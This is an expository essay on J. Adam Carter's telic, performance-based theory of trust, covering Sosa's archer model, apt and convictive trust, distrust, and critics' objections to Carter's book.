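# J. Adam Carter's telic theory of trust and the question of trusting AI

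## Earlier accounts of trust and the model Carter borrowed

J. Adam Carter holds that to trust someone is to make an attempt, which succeeds if that person takes care of something as entrusted. We can judge this attempt as we judge an archer's shot, by asking whether it succeeded, whether it was skilled, and whether it succeeded because it was skilled. Carter is a professor of philosophy at the University of Glasgow and works mainly in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. His university page lists papers on trust from 2020 onwards, a 2023 reply to Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp on trustworthy AI, and the book *A Telic Theory of Trust* (2024). The word "telic" comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or aim.

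Before Carter, philosophers mostly began by asking what state of mind a trusting person is in, and their standards for trusting well followed from the answer. Carter starts from the aim of trusting and takes his standards from a theory of skilled performance that the epistemologist Ernest Sosa developed for other purposes.

### Trust and reliance

A person may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. Philosophers call this three-place trust because it involves someone who trusts (the trustor), someone who is trusted (the trustee) and a task. Two-place trust is trust in the neighbour generally, without a particular task. According to *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Carter's entry with Simion in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers treat the three-place form as basic and suppose that general trust grows out of it, roughly as one forms a view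 of somebody from separate dealings. Paul Faulkner disagrees, pointing to infants, who trust their mothers without any thought of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton also disagree and compare trust to love, since hardly anyone would say that Antony's love for Cleopatra must involve a third term. Carter works with the three-place form, which suits his theory because he treats trusting as an attempt, and an attempt needs something that would count as its success.

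Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), modelled trust on entrusting, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. She imagined a babysitter who decides that the nursery would be better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but his conduct as a babysitter is untrustworthy because he took on more than the parents had left to him. Carter's account in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* (2020) can accommodate the same point. He writes that trust succeeds only when the trustee takes care of things "as entrusted", a phrase that can cover how the trustee does the task as well as the result.

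Trust also differs from reliance, which is depending on a person or thing to do something. In Katherine Hawley's example, the owner of a vase may be disappointed if the shelf under it gives way, but it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed by the shelf. If the owner had left the vase with a friend who carelessly dropped it, feeling betrayed could be appropriate. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as reliance plus something else, and they disagree about what that is.

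Baier thought that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may still have to buy food there. If they count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, they still rely on their fellow shoppers but no longer trust them. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. Baier's first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". The trustor puts something she cares about within another person's reach and is confident that the other will not harm it.

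Critics argue that goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects their main objections: people seem to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill in them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest instead. In a passage quoted in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Hawley explains Hardin's view with the vase again. I trust you with it because I suppose that you have made my interest in its safety one of your own. Hawley's own account is based on commitment rather than motives. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers. I rely on her, but she has promised nothing, so I have no complaint if she brings a smaller lunch one day. But if we have got used to eating together and have discussed the next day's menu,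 I might fairly expect an apology.

The added factor also determines what kinds of things one can trust. Karen Jones, who defended a version of the goodwill view in her early work, argued that only things with wills can have goodwill, so we can rely on machinery but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Her examples of non-human things with wills were firms and government bodies, so "artificial" is weak evidence of what she would have said about computers. Faulkner is more permissive. He recognises a thin kind of trust, which he calls predictive, made up of reliance and a belief that the trustee will come through. If the trustee doesn't, only disappointment is appropriate. Affective trust, as he calls it, adds the expectation that the trustee ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason, and only this kind of trust can be betrayed.

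Carter does not choose among these answers. His 2020 paper deals with trust between people and sets aside the sense in which a climber trusts a rope. He treats the question of whether a trustee must also act from goodwill, or in the belief that she has a commitment, as a detail that others may fill in.

### Trust as belief, as feeling and as hope

A separate dispute concerns the trustor's state of mind. Pamela Hieronymi and Benjamin McMyler hold that trust involves belief. In the simplest version of the view, to trust a colleague to return a laptop is to believe that she will return it. Trusting well is then believing well, so the trustor should have good evidence that she will return it.

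If trust is a belief, it is easy to see how trusting a person could give one a reason to accept what she says, because beliefs regularly give reasons for other beliefs. The view also separates trust from wishful thinking. Someone who lends £100 to a relative who rarely repays loans may be optimistic, but if he does not believe that the money will come back, it seems wrong to say that he trusts the relative to repay it. The difficulty for this view is that trust can conflict with evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Faulkner sees a tension between acting on trust and acting on evidence, and Judith Baker observed that trusting a friend can mean ignoring evidence of the friend's guilt. A belief held in that way would be a poor one, but it is much less clear that the trust would be poor too.

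Considerations like these have led other philosophers to treat trust as a feeling. For Jones, you trust your neighbour to bring back the garden tools only if you are optimistic that she will, whether or not you believe it. This optimism is an affective attitude, which Jones does not explain in terms of belief. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, the text of her Tanner Lectures at Princeton, also called trust and distrust feelings. She described trust as a pleasant sense that others are with us in our endeavours, and distrust as an anxious sense that they may be plotting our downfall. But in the same passage she wrote that if trust is cognitive, affective or conative (a matter of thought, feeling or will), it is all three, and she counted belief in the trustee's goodwill and competence as a component of trust.

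If trust is a feeling, a person trusts well when the feeling fits the situation. For Baier, the situation is other people's real attitude towards us, which the feeling seems to reveal. She requires less evidence than one would expect from a pure belief account. In 1986 she wrote that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill, "or at least the absence of good grounds" for expecting ill will or indifference. By that standard, a traveller who asks a stranger for directions may reasonably trust him without knowing anything about him.

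Victoria McGeer's account of trust centres on hope. In her best-known example, parents leave teenagers with the house or the family car. They believe the teenagers may well abuse the trust, but hope that trusting them will in time bring out more responsible behaviour. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It is hard to reconcile with the simple belief account, since the parents do not believe that the teenagers will behave responsibly this time. Here trust has more to do with what the trustor wants and is trying to bring about than with what she expects. Trusting well would presumably mean hoping well, that is, hoping for something worth having that the trust has some chance of helping to produce. It is doubtful how far the example generalises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats therapeutic trust as unusual, partly because parents who half expected the trust to be abused are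 more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed.

Carter later argued that none of these states supplies the right standard for good trust. His account allows the trustor to hold beliefs about the trustee but requires none in particular. On his definition, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an attitude towards a trustee and a task is trust just in case it succeeds if and only if the trustee takes care of the task as entrusted. Trusting a friend with a secret fails if the friend reveals it, much as a shot fails if the arrow misses the target.

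### Sosa's archer and driver

Sosa's model applies to any performance that has an aim, and he usually illustrates it with an archer. A shot is successful if it hits the target, competent if it comes from the archer's skill, and apt if it is successful because it is competent. A competent shot may still miss, since even excellent archers do. A performance can also succeed without competence; as Carter remarks, the poorest chess player's strategy might occasionally win.

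For Sosa, a shot is apt only if it succeeds because of the archer's skill, so a shot can be both successful and competent without being apt. In his example, an archer releases an arrow skilfully, a freak gust blows it off course, and a second gust happens to blow it back, so that it hits the target. The shot is successful and competent, but it is not apt because the archer's skill does not explain the hit.

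The model depends on the notion of a competence, which Sosa defines as a disposition to perform well, or reliably enough, in some domain. How reliable is enough depends on the domain. A baseball player who hits safely about 30 per cent of the time can have a competence to hit, but someone who falls off a bicycle on more than half of their attempts, in normal conditions, cannot ride one. In some professions the threshold is formal and conventional, while in hunting it is more a matter of intuition.

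Sosa also divides a competence into three parts, seat, shape and situation, which he explains through driving. The seat is the skill itself, which is in the driver's brain, nervous system and body and stays with her even when she is asleep or drunk. The shape is her condition at the time, such as being awake, sober and alert. The situation is the road, including its surface and lighting. The seat alone is the innermost competence, the seat and shape together are the inner competence, and all three are the complete competence, which is the ability to drive well and safely here and now.

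Carter illustrates the difference with a case adapted from John Maier. Akira, a prosecutor, stands alert in the courtroom with the defendant's deposition in her hand and enough evidence to convict. Now suppose that someone has drugged an exactly similar lawyer, taken away her papers and locked her in the courthouse basement. This second lawyer would certainly fail if she tried to prosecute, but she still has the skill and lacks only the shape and the situation for using it. Zakira, who is locked in the same basement, lacks the skill too and would have no idea how to proceed even if she were sober, upstairs and fully briefed.

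Somebody has a skill if they would succeed reliably enough when they tried in proper shape and in a proper situation. Similarly, a match is flammable if it would probably light when struck, provided that it is dry and there is plenty of oxygen, so failing to light when soaked does not count against it. An archer should be awake, sober and alert, with plenty of light and low winds. In Sosa's view, human interests set these limits, because we want to keep track of who would do well where doing well matters to us. That is sensible, but people who disagree about which conditions are normal for an activity can disagree about who is competent at it. They can then also disagree about which performances are apt, because Sosa counts a performance as apt only when its success comes from the complete competence. A drunk driver who gets home unharmed still has her driving skill, but her safe arrival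 is not apt because she was not in proper shape to drive.

Sosa developed this framework chiefly to explain knowledge. A belief is correct if and only if it is true, so it can hit or miss as a shot can. Some beliefs are true by luck. Others are true because the believer used a reliable cognitive skill, such as good eyesight in good light. Sosa calls these beliefs apt, and for him knowledge is apt belief. The example of the two gusts also has a counterpart in belief. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a person can have a true and well-justified belief that still isn't knowledge, because the justification has little to do with why the belief is true. For example, someone might read the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Philosophers who explain knowledge through the believer's abilities are called virtue epistemologists. One critic of their view, Jennifer Lackey,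 objects that when we learn something by being told it, much of the credit for our getting the truth seems to belong to the speaker. Carter notes the objection and says that Sosa's framework is useful for thinking about trust whatever one concludes about knowledge.

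## 2019–2020: lucky, skilled and reflective trust

In *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, published online in June 2019 and in print in 2020, Carter applied Sosa's model to trust. His account has a lower level, where trust succeeds through the trustor's skill, and a higher level, where the trustor also judges soundly how far her skill extends and this judgment guides her trust.

The paper starts from definitions that Carter expects most philosophers of trust to accept. Trust is an attitude towards people who we hope will take care of things as we have entrusted them, and it involves more than a negligible risk. Trust is successful when those people take care of things as entrusted. The definition includes hope because, for Carter, trust without any optimism would be no more than reliance. He doesn't claim that successful trust is always good overall. One burglar can successfully trust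 another to keep watch, and Baier had already pointed out that some trust relationships are immoral.

People trust badly in various ways. Naive people overestimate the goodwill of others, while cynical people see ill will that isn't there or underestimate what others can do. Someone may also overlook how much a betrayal would harm her, or how much the trustee would gain from it. Bad trust can still succeed, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trusting a person with a well-known record of unreliability who happens to come through this time. Someone who trusts well can also be let down when a normally reliable person fails through a fluke.

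### What makes a trustor competent

Carter defines trust competence as a disposition to trust successfully often enough when the trustor is in a fit state and a normal situation. A trustor in a fit state has ordinary mental functioning, including the capacity to assess risks, and nobody has coerced or tricked her into trusting. If someone poses as a doctor so well that even the most cautious patient could not detect it, a patient who takes his advice hasn't shown herself to be a poor judge of doctors. Similarly, we wouldn't test a driver's competence on a road where pranksters had replaced the 20 mph sign with one for 50 mph.

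Carter limits this exception to manipulation that leads to the trust. A trustor whose trustee betrays her afterwards may still have been in a fit state when she trusted him. It also matters that nobody could have detected the false doctor. Many betrayals begin with deceit, and if every trick excused the trustor, being easy to deceive would never count against anyone's competence.

A situation is normal when the risk, and the effort and skill the task demands of the trustee, are within ordinary bounds. Risk covers both what the trustor could lose and what the trustee could gain by betraying her. If a woman's friends would betray her only for an enormous fortune, that does not count against her competence in trusting them. But Carter adds that frequent failures in the face of ordinary temptation do count.

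A trustor can be competent without being infallible, just as Sosa's baseball player is competent with a 30% success rate. A single betrayal therefore does not prove that the trustor trusted badly. Carter (2022) suggests in *Therapeutic trust* that competence at basketball free throws might require a success rate of at least 70%, but he sets no figure for trust. If the threshold varies with what is entrusted, we might reasonably demand a better record from someone choosing childminders than from someone lending books.

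The test has a gap because it measures only how often a person's trust would succeed if she trusted. A cynic who trusts nobody but his own brother might pass easily, although Carter counts excessive cynicism as a failure to trust well. In later work, he considered when to refuse trust.

A competent trustor also does not have to be able to explain her choices, since what makes her reliable may be unconscious. Carter disagrees here with Hardin, who holds that the quality of trust depends on the trustor's up-to-date reasons for expecting the trustee to be trustworthy. Carter grants that such reasons are valuable, but thinks their value depends on the reliability of the trustor's underlying ability. In a world where everyone betrayed every trust, even a perfectly coherent set of reasons would not help her trust successfully.

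### One honest villager in a hundred

To show the difference between blind and well-placed trust, Carter's later paper *Trust and Trustworthiness* imagines someone who foolishly trusts the one trustworthy person in a village of tricksters. Because she is trustworthy, she does what he trusted her to do, so his trust succeeds. But he was lucky, since he used no skill in choosing her.

Carter gives no numbers, but suppose the village has 100 inhabitants, of whom one is honest. An indiscriminate trustor entrusts his savings to the first villager he meets, so his chance of getting them back is 1%. A discerning trustor first talks to everybody and watches how they treat one another. Suppose the honest villager passes her checks and two of the 99 tricksters fool her. If she chooses at random among these three, her chance is about 33%.

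Now suppose both of them choose the honest villager and get their money back. Both have trusted successfully, but his trust is blind because it did not come from any competence in trusting. It would have been equally blind if he had lost everything. Her trust came from an ability to tell honest people from tricksters, which made her success 33 times more likely than his.

She would still lose her savings two times out of three. This does not necessarily mean she lacks trust competence, because Carter gives a "city of liars" as an example of an abnormal environment, where failures do not count against a trustor. In an ordinary town where 90 out of 100 inhabitants are honest, his trust would succeed 90% of the time. Hers would succeed about 99.8% of the time if the honest inhabitants all passed her checks and tricksters fooled her at the same rate as before.

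If a 90% success rate is high enough, a definition based on reliability seems to make the indiscriminate trustor competent as long as he stays in the town. Carter presumably does not want this result, since he classes "the betrayal of the gullible" as trust that is neither competent nor successful. Carter could reply that the town's honesty explains the man's record and that the man contributes nothing to it, or he could set the threshold above 90%. We cannot tell from the definition alone which reply to accept.

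### Inspector Pazzi's luck

Trust can be both skilled and successful without succeeding because of the skill. In Carter's example, Inspector Pazzi is trying to catch an art thief and relies on a museum curator, Dr. Fell, for help. Pazzi knows that Fell has always been trustworthy, unlike some other experts he could have asked. The thief turns out to be Fell's lover. Fell could easily have betrayed Pazzi, but he tosses a coin and decides not to because of how it lands.

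Pazzi had good grounds for choosing Fell, so he is in a better position than the naive trustor in the village. But his trust succeeded because of the coin. It therefore lacks aptness, like the shot by Sosa's archer with the two gusts of wind. According to Carter, someone trusts aptly if and only if her successful trust manifests her complete trust competence, which combines skill, state and situation.

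The example requires an undemanding reading of "as entrusted". If Baier is right that we trust people to act from goodwill, a curator who decides by tossing a coin has arguably not done what Pazzi trusted him to do. Pazzi's trust would then have failed outright, even though he got the help he wanted.

Strictly speaking, the discerning trustor in the village may also not trust aptly when she finds the honest villager. Her skill helped her, but complete competence requires a normal situation, and a village of tricksters is not normal. This verdict seems harsh, since such a village is exactly where one would want to be discerning. In a normal environment, though, Carter sees no barrier to crediting a trustor's success to her ability, even if she could easily have trusted someone else who was mistaken.

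Pazzi gets his help whether or not his trust is apt, so one might wonder why aptness matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one possible argument. An achievement is a success that comes from competence, so apt trust is an achievement, and if achievements are valuable for their own sake, apt trust is too. Many philosophers would question that premise about value, because it seems to cover evil and trivial achievements as well. A safer claim is that only some achievements have this value, but nobody has settled whether apt trust is one of them.

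### Mr. X and Sherlock

In Carter's example, Mr. X has read *The Art of the Deal* and several books by Tony Robbins, and he overestimates his charm and influence. He entrusts Mrs. Y with information when the stakes are ordinary, and she does not betray him. Carter allows that this trust may be apt, because Mr. X is reliable enough under ordinary conditions. But he could easily have entrusted her with information that she could have passed on for a huge gain with little risk of detection, and he would not have been a reliable judge in that situation. He stayed within the limits of his competence by luck, because he has no idea where they are.

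Carter compares Mr. X to a basketball player who scores from within her range but doesn't know where it ends, and could easily have shot from outside it. A better player wants to score through skill and avoids shots that are too risky. In the same way, a trustor can aim for her trust to be apt as well as successful. To achieve this by more than luck, she needs a further competence that Mr. X lacks, the ability to judge reliably whether trusting in a given case would be apt.

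The truster therefore has to manage both the risk that the trustee will let her down and the risk that she is trusting in a situation beyond her competence. She takes the second risk even if the trustee comes through. People can be good at managing one risk and bad at managing the other, so Carter thinks we should cultivate both skills. For example, someone who learns to choose plumbers as well as she chooses friends has widened her trust competence, but she should also realise that she cannot yet choose investment advisers.

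Knowing one's limits is not enough unless that knowledge guides the decision to trust. In Carter's example, Sherlock trusts Mrs. Hudson with an important task, and she does it as entrusted. His trust is apt, and he correctly judges that he would not easily trust inaptly in these conditions. But he decided whether to trust her by tossing a coin, because life had become a little boring. Unlike Fell's coin, which determined whether the trustee would come through, this one determined whether Sherlock would trust at all, so his sound assessment of the risk does not guide his trust.

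Carter calls trust convictive if and only if it is apt and the trustor's competent assessment of the risk of trusting inaptly guides her to that aptness. He later calls it convictively apt trust in *A Telic Theory of Trust*. It requires the trustor to reflect mainly on her own competence, so she need not monitor the trustee in a way that would undermine trust.

Carter stipulates that Sherlock's trust is apt, though one may doubt this because a coin toss produced it. Perhaps Sherlock would never have tossed a coin over a stranger, in which case his skill would still explain why he trusted a reliable person, even though the coin explains why he trusted anyone at all.

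### What a good trustor may take for granted

Even convictively apt trust does not require the trustor to check everything that could go wrong. A poker player can play a hand excellently while assuming the lights will stay on, even if the electricity grid very nearly failed. Sosa says an athlete is not negligent for ignoring the possibility of an earthquake or a tornado. He calls the conditions that performers may take for granted in this way background conditions, and Carter gathers their features from several of Sosa's works. A background condition must hold for the performer's skill, state and situation to be in place, but it has nothing to do with the particular activity as such. The performer doesn't need to know that it holds, and her performance is no worse if it holds only by luck.

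Carter applies this to a loan. A trusts B to repay a debt online, B repays it as entrusted, and A's trust is convictive. To be in a fit state, A must have normal brain chemistry and be free from hypnosis. Even if someone very nearly slipped her a drug that she couldn't have detected and that would have stopped her understanding the details of the loan, she may take it for granted that she wasn't drugged, and the near miss doesn't make her trust any worse.

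A's situation also depends on background conditions. Repaying the loan requires little skill because online banking works. If it failed and experts charged exorbitant fees, B might need advanced financial mathematics to repay the right amount and document it properly. The risk is ordinary because markets and currencies are working well. If a cabal of oligarchs sabotaged them, A would be much more exposed and B would have much more to gain by keeping the money. Repayment also takes little effort because B can easily find A. If hackers had stolen A's identity, B would have to work hard to repay A rather than the thief. In Carter's examples, these disasters could easily have happened without A knowing, and she may still assume that they have not.

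A and Mr. X could both easily have trusted someone at abnormal stakes, but for different reasons, so this is not as unfair to Mr. X as it may seem. A's stakes would have changed because of a market crash, which has nothing to do with trusting as such, while Mr. X's would have changed because he was willing to trust at stakes he couldn't judge, and judging the stakes is a large part of trusting well.

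The distinction is harder to apply when the trustor has had a warning. If A had read that morning that her bank was about to fail, she could hardly ignore it. Carter's examples all concern dangers A knows nothing about, and it is unclear from them how much evidence would oblige her to investigate. He later proposed a more general rule about which risks a trustor may ignore.

### A further difference between trust and reliance

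Carter does not dispute the differences between trust and reliance that Baier, Jones and Hawley describe, but he adds another, based on the trustor's own part in meeting the aim. Whether reliance works out depends entirely on the person or thing relied on. If I rely on a self-centred colleague to behave as usual, only his behaviour determines whether I am disappointed. The success of trust also depends on what the trustee does, but Carter thinks that mature people want their trust to be apt, and not just to avoid betrayal. Meeting this fuller aim depends partly on them, because they must have chosen well when to trust.

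Carter argues that earlier theories have trouble explaining this. Hieronymi adds a belief to reliance, while Jones and Faulkner, as Carter reads them, add an expectation that the trustee will be moved by the trustor's reliance on her. On either view, whether the trust achieves its aim still depends only on things outside the trustor's own trusting.

This doesn't obviously separate trust from reliance, however. A climber who relies on a rope may also want more than luck. If she inspects several ropes and picks a sound one, and it holds because she chose well, her reliance seems apt in much the same sense. Carter could reply that reliance as such aims only at the rope holding. But the simplest kind of trust aims only at the trustee doing what they are trusted to do, so his distinction may be between careful and careless ways of depending on something.

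## 2021–2026: trust as an attempt, its risks, and objections to the book

In the 2020 paper, Carter evaluated trust as a performance but still defined it as a hopeful attitude. These ideas fit together awkwardly, because hoping that a friend will return a book is not obviously something one does, let alone does skilfully. In *Trust as Performance* (2022) and then in the book, Carter made trusting itself a performance. According to Joshua Kelsall's 2025 review of the book, Carter defines trusting as an attempt, made by relying on a trustee, to have the trustee take care of things as entrusted.

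This definition no longer includes hope, and reliance is now the means by which a trustor pursues her aim. A lender who is unhappy about handing over money can still trust the borrower if she is trying, by relying on him, to have the loan repaid as entrusted.

An attempt need not involve any visible activity. C. Thi Nguyen holds that trusting essentially involves refraining from certain attitudes, such as questioning. Carter sees no conflict with his own view, because refraining can be part of a performance, as when an opera singer has to be silent at the right places.

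### What did Walter Tell do?

According to legend, William Tell had to shoot an apple off the head of his son Walter, who stood still and let him. Alejandro Vesga, another reviewer of the book, compares Walter's trust with his father's shot. He says the comparison is difficult because we know what a shot is before we ask whether it was a good one, but it is unclear what Walter did that amounted to trusting.

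Carter's definition mentions taking care of things "as entrusted", but saying that trusting is entrusting doesn't explain much. Vesga considers some fuller explanations. Walter may have formed a mental state representing how he expected his father to act. Or his trust may have consisted partly in how he held his body, which made the shot possible, although plenty of trust involves no such coordination. Or trusting may mean honestly signalling to others how we expect them to act.

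Carter could answer that no single kind of act is required. People try to win at chess, at tennis and in court by doing different things, and each counts as an attempt to win because of its aim. Walter tried by standing still when he could have run, and a lender tries by handing over money without asking for security. This answer seems reasonable up to a point, but a boy who merely relied on his father's marksmanship would have stood just as still. The difference must therefore lie in the aim, which Carter describes with the phrase "as entrusted". He could explain that phrase by adopting Baier's goodwill or Hawley's commitment, but then he would no longer be neutral between them.

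Kelsall objects that the definition is so broad that it covers cases that do not seem to be trust. The phrase "as entrusted" is open enough to make such cases easy to construct. Suppose a loan shark lends £1,000 to a man who is terrified of him. The loan shark relies on the man to repay it and is trying to get his money back, but does not care why the man pays. If "as entrusted" means only "in the way the lender wanted", the loan shark trusts his victim. Carter can exclude this case because he says in *Trust and Trustworthiness* that a trustor aims at more than getting the thing done. If a borrower tries to cheat the lender and repays the loan by accident, the lender's reliance has succeeded but her trust has not. The loan shark would be content with that result, so he is only relying on the man. But excluding him commits Carter to saying something about the reasons for which a trustee must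 act.

### More evidence, better belief

Carter's main argument against belief accounts is that evidence affects trust and belief differently. More evidence makes a belief better. Some discernment also improves trust, since a gullible person trusts badly, but past a certain point further checking undermines trust. Vesga illustrates this with a patient who checks for himself that his doctor has prescribed the right medicine. The patient's belief about the medicine is now excellent, but he is hardly trusting the doctor. If trusting were simply believing, his trust should have improved too.

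The example changes two things, because the patient gains evidence and also stops depending on the doctor. Suppose he had learned instead that the doctor had prescribed correctly for 20 years. That is also strong evidence, but it would not undermine his trust. By Carter's own standards it should help, as Inspector Pazzi's knowledge of Dr. Fell's record did. Hawley can explain the difference, because she thinks trusting someone involves relying on them as well as having a belief about their commitments. The patient who checks everything still thinks well of the doctor but no longer relies on her. Carter's argument therefore works against the simplest belief account, but much less well against accounts that combine belief with reliance.

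Kelsall finds the case against belief accounts unconvincing. He also points out that the standards of success, competence and aptness do not depend on Carter's definition of trust. Someone who thinks trust is a belief could adopt all three, provided they agree with Sosa that believing is a performance. For example, if trusting a colleague with a laptop is believing that she will return it as entrusted, the belief is true in exactly the cases where Carter would call the trust successful. The two views would then differ mainly over whether someone can trust without the belief.

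Hieronymi says that such trust is less than full. In her example, I tell you two secrets, one fully believing that you will keep it and the other with doubts, perhaps because I think friends should trust one another. You give both away for the same reasons. Hieronymi thinks the first betrayal is worse because there was more trust to betray. Carter replies that completely irrational confidence in you would not make the betrayal any worse. Intuitions may differ, since many people think it especially bad to betray someone who trusts completely, however foolishly. Hieronymi also notes that a teenager who finds out that his parents had doubts can fairly complain, "But you don't really trust me". Carter answers that he could just as naturally thank them for trusting him despite their doubts. Neither remark seems to settle the matter.

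The main example of trust without belief is therapeutic trust, like that of the parents in McGeer's example who trust their teenagers. Carter argues that it has a distinct aim, to build trust through successful trust. If you trust your 16-year-old nephew to look after the house, you fail if he throws a party. You also fail if he looks after it perfectly but feels no closer to you, or if he comes to trust you only because he spent the weekend reading false stories about sacrifices you had made for him. Skill includes choosing a task of the right size, since looking after a small cactus is too easy to build any trust, while an enormous responsibility is likely to end in failure. The other person must also be open to a closer relationship. In one of Carter's cases, a babysitter does her job well, but a recent trauma has closed her off from trusting anyone. Carter does not count such failures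 against the trustor's competence. He calls this kind of trust "overriding" because the wish to build trust overrides doubts that would otherwise lead one to choose somebody else. Ordinary trust also tends to strengthen relationships, which he calls default therapeutic trust, but its success doesn't depend on this. Since overriding therapeutic trust requires everything that ordinary trust requires and more, Carter considers it harder to do well.

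Carter has a related objection to accounts that equate trust with a feeling or a desire. As Vesga summarises it, the standards for good feelings and desires either conflict with the standards for good trust or are unrelated to them. Optimism could be an example. Psychologists often describe it as a pattern of attention, and Carter gives the example of a driver stranded on a highway who concentrates on what he can do, such as walking to a petrol station. A parent might similarly dwell on a teenager's good traits and past successes. This may be healthy, but it hardly shows that lending him the car was wise. A defender of Jones could reply that the optimism must also fit the facts about the teenager. That would bring her standard much closer to Carter's, though it would still be a standard for a feeling.

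Karen Frost-Arnold has proposed that trusting someone means accepting, in practical reasoning, that they will do what they are trusted to do. One can accept this without believing it, so her account easily covers therapeutic trust. Carter objects that it cannot distinguish good trust from bad. Suppose you lend your car to a teenager with a patchy record. You have no wish to build trust and just want the car back safely on Monday. Lending it is foolish, but the only evidential limit in Frost-Arnold's account is that you must not believe he will fail.

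### Implicit trust, deliberative trust and distrust

A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing as a car slows normally trusts the driver without thinking about it. Carter calls this implicit trust. It aims only at success, and the trustor doesn't have to intend anything, because the aim can come from the function of whatever in her produces the trust. Similarly, hearts have the function of pumping blood, although no one intends them to.

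In deliberative trust, the trustor considers whether to trust and aims to do so if and only if her trust would be apt. She falls short of this aim if her trust succeeds only by luck, or if she turns away somebody she could have trusted aptly. When she meets the aim through sound judgment about her own trusting, her trust is convictively apt in the sense of the 2020 paper. In that paper, Carter compared careless trust to guessing. If we wanted true answers and did not mind errors, we would guess whenever we were unsure.

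Carter holds that apt deliberative trust is of higher quality than apt implicit trust. This sounds odd in close relationships. If a woman stops to consider whether she can trust her husband to collect their daughter from school, and soundly concludes that she can, it is hard to believe that she trusts him better than a wife who never wondered. Carter's best reply is probably that he is evaluating trust as trust. In *Therapeutic trust* he makes a comparison with a sharp knife, which is good as a knife whatever else is good or bad about it. The wife who never wondered may have the happier marriage even if the other woman's trust is better as trust.

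Carter's theory also treats distrust as a performance. A person who distrusts refrains from trusting, but with the same aims she would have in trusting. Implicit distrust succeeds if trusting would have failed, and deliberative distrust succeeds if trusting would have been inapt. Carter separates both from mistrust, where a person is not trying to trust well at all. Distrust is like a singer's silence during a rest in the score, which is part of her performance, while mistrust is like the silence of someone who stayed at home.

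This fills a gap in the 2020 definition of trust competence, which a cynic could satisfy by trusting nobody except his reliable brother. If he lived in the town where 90 of the 100 inhabitants are honest and refused to trust any of them with his savings, only 10 of his 100 refusals would succeed. He would therefore be bad at distrusting, even if he never lost any money.

The same refusal can also fail at one of distrust's two aims and achieve the other. Suppose an honest stranger at a station offers to watch a traveller's laptop, and she refuses. If she refuses without thinking, her distrust fails, because he would have looked after it. But if she had no way of telling whether he was honest, trusting him would have succeeded only by luck, so a considered refusal achieves its aim. This seems right, since she made no mistake in turning him down. Hawley would not call this distrust. According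 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and yet not rely on them to meet it, and the stranger had promised nothing. Her definition explains better than Carter's why distrust is insulting, since his covers many refusals that nobody would resent.

### Checking on the babysitter

Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy beforehand. Jeremy Wanderer and Leo Townsend give the example of a parent who hires a babysitter and spends the evening out watching her through a hidden "nanny-cam". The parent keeps getting better evidence about the babysitter but is failing to trust her. The puzzle is that reducing the risk involved in trust looks like a way to trust better, yet reducing it by monitoring seems to destroy the trust.

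In 2020 Carter answered that a good trustor reflects mainly on her own competence. The parent could do this without spying on anyone, by asking herself whether she is a good judge of babysitters and whether she was too tired or rushed to choose well. Carter claimed only to have bypassed the puzzle, since he did not say which of the ideas behind it is false.

The two kinds of reflection probably don't separate so neatly. To see that he was near the limits of his competence, Mr. X would also have had to consider what his information was worth to Mrs. Y and how easily she could have sold it. These facts concern the trustee's temptations, but Carter's "mainly" allows for them, and considering them before trusting someone is different from watching her afterwards. Reflection on oneself can undermine trust too, though. A parent who spends the whole evening wondering whether she chose well doesn't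 seem to trust the babysitter much more than the parent with the camera does.

Some precautions are compatible with trust. In Carter's example, you lend a teenager your car and buy extra insurance. You still trust him, because the insurance limits the damage if he crashes but doesn't make a crash less likely. Hiring a team to accompany him would be different, because it would reduce the chance of a crash. Arnon Keren holds that trusting involves declining to take precautions, and Carter grants that this may be true when we trust what someone tells us. The obvious precaution there is to look for further evidence, and once we have it, we no longer depend on the speaker's word.

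This distinction is useful but too simple to settle which monitoring is acceptable. For example, leaving a babysitter a list of the child's allergies makes a disaster less likely, but nobody would call that distrust.

### Which risks may a trustor ignore?

The book approaches monitoring through a rule about negligence that Carter first developed for performances in general. In *De Minimis Normativism* (2021), Carter imagines the basketball player Stephen Curry practising free throws at midnight. Outside, a beaver gnawing at a utility pole very nearly cuts off the lights, but Curry, unaware of this, makes his 113th shot in a row. Working lights are a background condition here, as they were for the poker player, so for Sosa the near miss does not count against the shot. In a second version, lactic acid has built up in Curry's muscles, and he is almost too tired to shoot reliably but doesn't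 realise it. Sosa would say that he should have been paying attention.

Carter accepts both verdicts but thinks that background conditions do not explain them. Players cannot breathe without normal atmospheric pressure, so by Sosa's definition it is a background condition that they may ignore. But a drop in pressure can also stiffen their joints, which puts them in bad shape much as lactic acid does. Air pressure therefore seems to be both a background condition and a factor in the players' shape. If Sosa requires players to watch for changes in pressure, he risks demanding too much of them.

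Carter's alternative draws on the theory of social norms and on work on *de minimis* risks, which are small enough to disregard. On this view, a trustor may ignore a risk only if following the rules that sustain cooperation would not have dealt with it. Vesga's example is a once-in-a-lifetime computer fault that makes a doctor prescribe the wrong medicine. Patients keep the relationship working by, for instance, describing their symptoms honestly and mentioning their allergies, but none of this protects them from the fault, so they may ignore it. A patient who has kept his allergy to himself may not ignore the danger of an allergic reaction.

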